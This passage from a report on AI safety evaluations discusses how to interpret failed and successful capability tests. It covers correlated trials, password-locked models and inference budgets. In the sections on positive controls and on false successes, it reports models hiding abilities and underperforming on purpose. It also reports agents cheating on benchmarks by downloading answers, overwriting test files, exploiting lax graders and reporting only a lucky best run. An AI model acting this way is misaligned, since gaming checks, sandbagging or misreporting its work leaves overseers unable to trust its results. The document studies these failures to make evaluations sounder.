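The floor depends on judgments that the failures cannot settle. It would be 23% if the starting chance were 50% instead of 20%. Starting from a supposedly neutral assumption does not avoid the problem, because two standard neutral priors for an unknown success rate give different average estimates after ten failures, 8.3% and 4.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using the information available and being open about the remaining uncertainty. For a safety case, that means writing down where the 20% and the 30% came from.

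Engineers who certify safety-critical software face a similar floor. (They call the dangerous event a "failure", so their failure-free record corresponds to a null result here.) *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults. The assessor also thinks the test outcomes may be positively correlated, so that one failure-free test makes the next more likely. In the paper's worst-case analysis, after enough failure-free tests, either the software is perfect or the tests all share the same outcome. If the assessor gives correlation a 10% chance (a figure chosen for illustration), confidence in the required reliability levels off at 87.5%.

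Salako and Zhao also show that if the software cannot be perfect, a long enough failure-free record eventually lowers confidence. A small change to the running example produces the same effect. Suppose the method has a 30% chance of working on neither kind of model, but if it does work, even an incapable model succeeds by luck in one trial in a thousand. The chance of capability is then 7.4% after 100 failures, 12% after 1,000 and 19.8% after 5,000, which is almost its starting value. After 5,000 trials, even an incapable model should have had a few lucky successes if the method worked. The developer has learned mainly that the method doesn't work, so its results are no evidence about the model.

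A different kind of evidence can lower the figure below the floor if it does not share the method's weakness. In the running example, a second method with an independent 30% chance of missing the capability would eventually lower the figure from 7% to 2.2%. If it missed the capability in exactly the same cases as the first method, the figure would stay at 7%.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, study this for software, combining statistical tests with a formal check against the specification. In one plausible example, the second argument cuts the remaining doubt to a third. But both arguments can depend on the same assumptions. For example, an error in the specification could make the formal check wrong and mislead the people who judge the test outputs. Littlewood and Wright even find cases where a fully supportive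 second argument lowers confidence.

### Trials that fail together

A method that cannot work at all is the extreme case of correlated trials. Milder correlation is more common. Test designers often write dozens of prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if trials in the same group are no more alike than trials in different groups, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. For groups of size $m$, the effective sample size is

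$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 500 prompts are written from 20 templates, 25 from each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each template, they are worth about 147 independent prompts. Using 147 instead of 500 in the formula raises the upper bound from 0.6% to 2%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate and recommends modelling the groups directly. A beta-binomial model, which does this by letting success rates vary between templates, gives a bound of 1.2%, still twice the original.

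If all the trials belong to a single group, the effective sample size can never exceed $1/\rho$. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns people's ratings of chatbot answers, shows how quickly the number of trials needed grows near that limit. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the limit is 10, which no finite number of trials can reach. An effective sample size of 9 takes 81 trials, and one of 9.9 takes 891.

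In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran AI agents based on nine models 2,128 times on simulated office databases and checked whether they made harmful changes that nobody could properly undo. Across 100 pairs of a model and a task, the correlation between runs of the same pair was 0.212. An earlier benchmark, ClawsBench, reported 0.48, but for task scores instead of harmful changes, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

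At a correlation of 0.212 between runs, ten runs of one task count as about 3.4 independent runs, and no number of repeats would count as more than 4.7. This discount applies only when the developer wants an average over many tasks. When the developer wants to know whether a model ever causes damage on one particular task, each fresh run is a new trial. Khurdi found that no task led to damage on every run. In his development set, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on average for the 13 pairs where damage occurred. The most capable model had one such task and caused damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, one run would miss the damage 84% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 18% of the time.

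A tester therefore needs many tasks as well as several runs of each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends calculating the margin of error from the per-task averages, because pooling all the runs would treat them as independent.

Developers sometimes leave it unclear what they are counting. In the Claude 2 report that Kaur cites, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. That gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual answers, and the report does not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

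### Why a hundred probes can be one trial

An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. If the expert starts with the wrong idea about how to bring out the capability, all hundred prompts may fail for that reason. A second independent trial needs a different expert or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her formulas in their own favour by counting such prompts as separate trials.

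Whether the failures are independent makes a large difference in the running example. A hundred independent failures lower the chance that the model has the capability from 20% to 7%. If they were all probes in one campaign, and the whole campaign had a 10% chance of success when the method works, the chance would fall only to 18.9%.

A skilled campaign should have a much better chance than that, so its failure can be much stronger evidence than the failure of a single prompt. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign reports success 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Getting the same reduction from a fixed list would take about 4,400 failed prompts at the rates of 0.1% and 0.05% used earlier. To justify the 90%, a developer would need to try the procedure on a positive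 control, a model known to have the capability.

Both percentages matter, because if the same procedure also reported success against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign would cut the odds by only a third. Readers can't interpret a red team's failures if it publishes only its success rate against vulnerable models.

### Adding up failures on parts of a task

Testers can learn more from a few failures by dividing a long task into stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published 2024 evaluation of two Gemini 1.0 models. The evaluators divided one task into four stages and ran the model ten times from a prepared position at each stage, and every run failed.

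Ten failures on the whole task would give an upper bound of 31% on the model's success rate, at the 97.5% confidence level used in the reanalysis. The stage results allow a much lower bound because the model has to pass all four stages. The whole-task success rate compatible with the 40 failures is highest when the success rate at every stage is 8.8%. The chance of passing all four in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

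Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. The answer depends on how much progress each failure destroys. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, it is at least 169, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the attacker keeps each completed stage, it is only ten. Both figures are based on the same 40 failures, so whoever writes the safety case has to state which situation applies.

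The calculation also assumes that success at one stage does not make success at the next more likely. Suppose one hidden factor, such as a particular way of prompting, is present in 5% of campaigns and makes every stage succeed. Each stage tested separately would show a success rate of 5%. Multiplying the four rates would give a 1 in 160,000 chance of completing the task, but the true chance would be 1 in 20. The tests cannot rule this out, because they examine each stage from a separate starting point. The attacker might also find a route that skips a stage.

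### How far the best score may fall short

Many evaluations measure a level of ability instead of giving a pass or a fail. To set an upper bound, the developer has to estimate how far the true level is above the highest level found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that most risk evaluations underestimate the worst case because of this gap, and that current methods cannot estimate the worst case with high confidence.

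Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple model of the gap between an AI system's true level of danger and the highest level that tests have found. They place dangers on a single scale and suppose that tests detect them at a rate of $k$ per unit of the scale. If $k$ is constant and the true level is well above zero, the chance that the gap exceeds $x$ is $e^{-kx}$. The gap then averages $1/k$, and its 95% upper bound is about $3/k$, which is another form of the rule of three.

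Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with a danger threshold at 5. In their weaker testing scenario, the detection rate $k$ is about 0.5, so the estimate is on average two units too low. But by the time the model reaches level 10, the chance that testers have failed to detect that it crossed the threshold is under 10%. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, it exceeds 80%.

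These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never report a danger that isn't there. But they show how a developer with good tests of current abilities could still miss a dangerous ability that emerges later. Bova and colleagues find a different problem when all the effort moves to the hardest tests. The estimate lags further and further behind until the AI model reaches the range those tests cover, so the developer gets little warning that a threshold is near.

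## How to find out whether failures come from the model or from the test

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on exploiting a common kind of software flaw, and Meta concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence "in their present states". Later that year Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, gave the same model the same tests with better tools and more attempts. It scored 1.00, so its earlier failures came from how it was tested.

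A developer can check whether a null result comes from the model or from the test before relying on it. It can try the test on a positive control, fine-tune the model, raise the computing budget until scores level off, and bring in independent teams. It can then leave a safety margin for any remaining error.

### What Project Naptime changed

Meta's prompt gave the model the source code of a short program and asked for an input that would make the program crash or print a particular result. The model had to reply with that input alone, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. A human expert working this way would probably have failed too.

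Glazunov and Brand built Naptime, a system that let the model work more like a security researcher. The model could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts for calculations and watch the program in a debugger. It had up to 16 steps to correct its mistakes, and the system automatically checked the model's answer. Glazunov and Brand also ran several separate attempts on each program, because models rarely explored more than one idea well in a single run.

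The table shows scores on the buffer overflow tests, in which the program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

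(The first column is Google's attempt to reproduce Meta's results, which is why GPT-4 Turbo has 0.02 and not 0.05.)

Repeating Meta's test would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only to 0.20 with twenty attempts, and every success earned half credit for an input of about the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with that prompt to level off around 0.50 no matter how many attempts they allowed.

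The two weaker models still did badly with Naptime, which looks like a real limit of the models, but the improved test had also been underestimating at least one of them. Meta's prompt and Naptime's both left out that the task was to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

On a harder group of tests, Naptime raised the top score from 0.24 to 0.76, but this overstates the gain. Some of the programs had an unintended easy way to crash, and when that was removed, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Part of the remaining gain came from a tool that detects memory errors more reliably. By itself, this tool raised the model's single-attempt score with Meta's prompt from 0.12 to 0.26.

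Naptime overturned Meta's scores but not Meta's broader conclusion. Glazunov and Brand still thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. The test programs were short and artificial, and each was certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

AI systems quickly got better at finding software flaws and carrying out simulated attacks. Naptime developed into a system called Big Sleep, which in October 2024 found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, according to Google Project Zero (2024). *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that finalists in a US government competition detected 86% of planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos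 Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. These later gains combine better models with better tools, so they don't show how much the 2024 tests missed.

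### Positive controls

The simplest positive control is a stronger model that openly shows the capability. If that model fails, the test is broken. If it passes, the test may still fail to bring out the capability in a weaker model, just as Naptime's prompt worked for GPT-4 Turbo but not for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A more demanding control is a model that has the capability but does not normally show it.

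In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built controls of this kind. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

| Method | What it recovered | Where it fell short |
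|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good worked answers | Nearly all the ability in programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions | Criticising faulty code |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Part of the ability | Often far below the full level, however many answers they used |
| Fine-tuning on good answers from only part of the locked material | Usually as much as answers from all of it | Mixed results across multiple-choice subjects |
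| Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers | Most of the ability in programming and criticising code | Mathematics, when the locked model started out very weak |

Fine-tuning needed surprisingly little data. For tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. The examples also unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to recover ability in the locked subjects, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless chemistry can't assume that this would bring out a hidden ability in dangerous chemistry.

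The quality of the fine-tuning examples mattered more than their number. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 for its weapons and cyber tests on answers from an earlier Claude, and they say their results weaken the conclusions drawn from such tests. Reinforcement learning doesn't need good examples, but the model has to produce some good answers by chance before training can reward them, so this method recovered nothing when the locked model produced only random text.

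In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they trained models with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations when the password is absent. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. A developer who had tested these models with prompts alone would have wrongly concluded that they couldn't program.

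Such results can replace a guess with a measurement. The 7% floor in the running example came from an invented 30% chance that the testing method could not detect the capability. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 15%, a developer would need the method to succeed on 19 independent controls in a row, by the same calculation as for failed trials, since $0.85^{19}$ is just under 5%. Nineteen copies of one model with different passwords would not be independent, because a method that works on one would probably work on all.

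The controls also need to be similar to the model under test, and nobody knows how similar password-locked models are. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately trained the hidden ability into their models, which may make it easier to bring back than one that nobody has noticed. They also did not try to imitate a model or developer that resists testing, although a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning can help against this, but its success against a simple password is only modest evidence that it would work.

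### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Once a method works on the controls, the developer can apply it to the real model. If the model still fails after fine-tuning on the dangerous task, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than a failure with prompting alone. A success is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model a new ability. If the model's weights are downloadable, though, whether the ability is new hardly matters, because anyone can do the same training.

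OpenAI tried this before it released the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges by writing and running code.

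The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. It was slightly better at some biology tasks than other models with downloadable weights, but did not substantially advance what people could already do with those models.

OpenAI tried to set an upper bound by looking for the most that a determined attacker could get out of gpt-oss. The bound holds only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly, which is itself a claim that a model can't do something, and if no attacker can get much more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The second assumption gets weaker with time, because OpenAI cannot recall the weights and people can go on applying new training methods and tools to them for years.

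### Larger budgets until scores level off

Many tests stop a model after a set number of tokens. If the success rate is still rising at that point, a higher limit would probably raise the score.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the company Irregular in March 2026, found that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. A run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At the average price, the amateur with $1,000 in the cyber template could afford about 100 such runs, so a developer who stops at a few million tokens is testing with less than even that attacker could use.

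*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of larger budgets in several fields. The table shows the average gain over the budgets that published tests normally use.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
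| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because of the token budget at which the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports gains of about 25% on the same two tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the success rates of all ten models were still rising at the 50-million-token limit.

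Models need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI measures this effect using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

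Failed runs don't always show whether the budget was to blame, and the only way to find out is to raise the limit. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of finding and fixing real software flaws, more than half of Claude Opus's runs hit the cost limit, and raising it from $5 to $10 increased Opus 4.5's success rate from 11.0% to 19.2%. But in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model that hit its token limit on 81% of its failed tasks in the Cybench suite gained almost nothing from a much larger budget.

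Extra spending can also be wasted. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on a test of investigating cyberattacks while using about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models. Other agents sometimes spent more on searches after they had already missed the crucial evidence.

It is hard to establish that a success curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level if the success rate rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling must add less than 0.3 points. With 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five runs of each, one extra success adds 0.28 points and two add 0.56, so a single run can decide whether the curve counts as level. FrontierMath had only 12 problems and 60 runs for each model and test condition. Even if the last doubling adds no successes there, by the rule of three,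 the true gain could still be as large as about 5 points, or larger if runs of the same problem tend to fail together.

Scores can also stay flat with more of one kind of effort but rise with more of another. On HealthBench, larger token budgets hardly helped, but letting models submit more than one answer raised their scores by 14 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 9 points when the model got no feedback and 25 when it learned whether each answer was right. An attacker who can check whether an exploit works gets that feedback, so the test should provide it too.

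A null result is most convincing when the curve is flat at a low level and another model does well on the same test. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well short of the end, while Mythos Preview completed the attack. Mythos Preview served as a positive control, so Sonnet 4.5's failure probably reflects its own limits.

Mythos Preview's failure on a second AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, is much weaker evidence. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers, so the result doesn't show what it could do with the rest. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks. A newer version of Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both simulations.

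The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 questioned its $50 budget on an RNA design task. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changed as the budget rose, or explain why the existing limit was enough. The request is reasonable because the model did not appear to have reached its best possible score. At $50 for a million tokens, even ten times the budget would cost only $500 a run.

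### Independent teams

Outside testers are less likely to share the developer's mistaken ideas about how to bring out a capability. Google researchers overturned the result Meta had reported for OpenAI's model. AISI and Irregular each found the effect of larger budgets using their own private tasks.

Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, is weak in this respect. The outside reviewers agreed with the conclusion but noted how much it depended on a few people's judgment. Some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one in three qualified chemists could get seriously dangerous help from the model, a panel of three would include no such chemist about 30% of the time.

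Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, such as acting autonomously, but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological capabilities. The reviewers suggested, as a minimum, letting an outside assessor see the unpublished evidence and ask questions about it. The assessor could then judge whether Anthropic had interpreted its tests sensibly, but finding a capability that those tests had missed would take new tests by another team.

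Academic studies can provide independent results, but they often describe old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available when each test took place. In 10,341 of the papers, or 82%, even the strongest model tested was behind the best one available. The typical gap was 10.45 points, somewhat larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it had been growing by about 4 points a year.

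These gaps are uncertain because most papers do not give the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the typical gap was only 3.5 points. Many papers also leave out how they ran the model. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode and whose full text the audit could check, only 21% reported whether the mode was on.

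About half the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A reader could easily conclude that "AI cannot do this" from a paper about an already outdated model. But the audit does not show that such conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, and the models in papers with negative results were no more outdated than those in papers with positive results. The papers also covered fields such as medicine, law and education, not dangerous capabilities in particular.

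In a safety case, a published failure counts as evidence about a new model only if someone shows that the model tested was at least as capable and that the testers used comparable tools and budgets. Otherwise, the developer has to run the test again.

### A safety margin

After these checks, the developer still needs a margin between the best score found and the danger threshold. It can estimate how large that margin should be from the measured effects of better testing. Suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 8 hours on cyber tasks, and a model tested with 2.5 million tokens reaches 2 hours. On AISI's figures, raising the budget to 50 million tokens could by itself raise the horizon sevenfold, to 14 hours, so a fourfold margin would be too small. The developer would need either a much larger margin or a test at 50 million tokens. Even then, it would have to leave room for improvements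 in tools and prompts.

A margin can cover a modest shortfall in a test that basically works, but it could not have corrected Meta's buffer overflow test, where the measured score was near the bottom of the scale and the true score was at the top. This is why the positive control has to come first.

The test also needs tasks hard enough to show the limit of a model's ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of even the longest tasks in its cyber suite, which take a person up to 12 hours, so it could not say with any precision how much longer a task the models could handle. The 14-hour figure is also less certain than the 2-hour one, because it is longer than any task in that suite.

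### Whether tests can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests cannot set upper bounds on what a model can do. They say there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's full ability, and use Naptime as their main example. A model may also learn during a task, so if it narrowly fails each part of an attack in testing, instructions or examples in the prompt might supply the little it lacks.

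Other researchers accept bounds that depend on stated assumptions, as in the cyber template and the stage-by-stage calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that more computing no longer lets a model solve new tasks. Testing with such a budget would support a bound for the tools and procedures AISI used.

Neither side thinks that failed tests alone prove inability, and Barnett and Thiergart also want the assumptions stated. In their other paper that year, *Declare and Justify*, they propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the defence. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can justify the assumptions well enough.

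For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may be possible. The testers don't have to find everything the model could do, only everything that attackers could get it to do. Let $A$ be the set of ways in which attackers could use the model, and let $s(w)$ be the score that a particular way $w$ produces. If the testers have tried something at least as effective as every way in $A$, and their best score is $b$, then

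$$\max_{w \in A} s(w) \le b.$$

If testers can get at least as much out of a model as any attacker could, their best score is an upper bound on misuse, even if a method that no attacker could find would score higher. Testers can make this assumption more plausible by fine-tuning the model and using a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that companies could stop a determined government from stealing them. They also doubt that testers can match a government's expertise.

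The argument doesn't work for a model that might act against its developers' wishes. The relevant limit is then what the model could do for itself, which might include things no tester had thought of. Fine-tuning would not reliably reveal an ability that exceeds any human's, because nobody could write the worked examples. The experiments with password-locked models support this concern, since fine-tuning on poor examples often recovered far less than the full ability.

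If a method has brought out the same hidden ability in many varied controls, its failure on a new model is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model lacks that ability. Barnett and Thiergart therefore go too far when they say that a failure to find a capability is not strong evidence of its absence, but they are right that few developers can yet show such a record for the capabilities that matter most. Current methods can set an upper limit on what amateurs could do with a closely guarded model, if the developer has tested with larger budgets and better tools than the amateurs will have. Setting a similar limit for governments, or for a model acting on its own, would require assumptions that nobody can yet support.

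## How to check a report that the model succeeded

In the running example, a long run of failures has left a 7% chance that the model has the dangerous capability. Now a second testing method, which doesn't share the first one's weakness, produces a report that the model succeeded. Suppose the second method produces such a report half the time if the model is capable and 2% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.02 = 25, and Bayes' rule gives the new chance of capability:

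$$\frac{0.07 \times 0.5}{0.07 \times 0.5 + 0.93 \times 0.02} \approx 65\%.$$

The other 35% is the chance that the model lacks the capability and the report is false. Whether the developer can reduce that doubt depends on what could have caused a false report and how quickly someone can rule those causes out.

### Ways a reported success can be wrong

A faulty grader can accept a wrong answer. In 2025, Robert Lange and colleagues reported that their AI system had written a set of kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips. The KernelBench benchmark tests such kernels on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, re-examined the kernels and found that the originally reported share of correct ones was 31 percentage points too high.

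A model can also find the answer instead of working it out. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test records for such cases. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a capture-the-flag challenge, searched it for the secret string and submitted the string. In another, agents found a secret string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

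If the model learned the answer during training, the transcript may show nothing unusual. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, carried this risk because it used the same secret strings in every run. A memorised exploit could work against a real target, but a memorised string would not help. CVE-Bench now generates new strings for each run.

Some tests can be passed without doing the intended task. One CVE-Bench challenge is meant to test whether a model can build a request that sends a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

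When people repeat a report of a model's success, they may leave out the human help it received. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, some staff said that the model sometimes finished week-long research tasks in less than a day "with some human handholding". Without that phrase, the claim would suggest that the model worked alone.

A report may also describe only the best of many runs. A user asked Claude Mythos Preview to speed up some code, and the model finished by running about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. In notes that Anthropic quotes, the model gave the typical time as about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky 7.473 as a "NEW BEST".

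Testers can make the same mistake. Anthropic ran each of its automated research tests on Opus 4.6 30 times and usually reported the highest score. If every run had a 2% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one in 30 runs would be 45%. Even if a capable model were certain to produce a report, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.2, and the 7% would rise to 14% instead of 65%. The 2% in the running example therefore has to be the chance of a false success across the whole campaign. Reporting the best run still makes sense for a misuse claim, since an attacker can also choose their best run, but someone has to check that run. Anthropic did this by hand for Mythos Preview's top scores.

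Finally, the report may name the wrong model or leave out the settings. Opus 4.6 made one program 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 190 times faster with the standard one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental scaffold. CAISI gave models internet access on a programming test that other evaluators ran without it, and learned of the difference only by reading the other evaluators' transcripts.

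### CVE-Bench and the audit of agent benchmarks

CVE-Bench shows how much such errors can matter in a test of a dangerous capability. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by the benchmark's developers Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two large repairs.

One flaw was in tasks that required an agent to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server. In a pilot experiment, an agent based on GPT-4o, a relatively weak model, kept succeeding at one of these difficult tasks. The developers found that the agent was contacting the server directly over the test network, without attacking the application. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the application. The fix affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10 percentage points.

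The larger repair concerned an attack that extracts information from a database by making it pause and timing the replies. The grader checked the database's log for the command SLEEP. But an agent could put that command in a part of the query that never ran, and the log would still contain it. The new version requires agents to extract data from a particular column. The change affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 points.

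The developers found these faults with a checklist from the wider audit by Zhu and colleagues. The audit's authors studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience, and drew up questions of three kinds:

- Can an agent pass the task only if it has the capability?
- Does the grader report success only if the agent has completed the task?
- Do the benchmark's developers disclose its weaknesses?

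They then applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven benchmarks had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten fell short in their reporting.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents could overwrite the files that tested their work | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
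| τ-bench, airline tasks (customer service) | Doing nothing counted as success on impossible requests | An agent that returned empty replies scored 38% |
| KernelBench (graphics-chip programs) | Tests never varied array shape or memory layout | Correctness 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unvalidated AI grader | Up to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks (using a computer) | Websites had changed since the test was written | One agent's score 28 points too low |

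The do-nothing agent outscored one based on GPT-4o. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by exploiting the fault, but agents didn't normally score that. The ten benchmarks were chosen for their popularity and range, so the audit doesn't give a failure rate for tests in general. But a developer can't assume that a well-known benchmark has a sound grader.

### How often false successes happen

A search of CAISI's old records found that agents had succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and in 4.8% of runs on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench. Hamin and Edelman call these figures lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. The strength of a reported success as evidence depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the false rate in the running example were 0.3% instead of 2%, the report would raise the chance of capability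 to 93%, but if the rate were 4.8%, the chance would rise only to 44%.

Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks without being asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and says none of those results includes a successful cheat, to the best of its knowledge.

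A model can find many chances to cheat if it looks for them. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three leading models to pass 1,860 computer tasks without solving them. The models couldn't see the graders' code, but they found a way to cheat on 409 of the tasks (22%).

Cheating can make a test result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, using a 50% success rate instead of 80% (METR, 2026). The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

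| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

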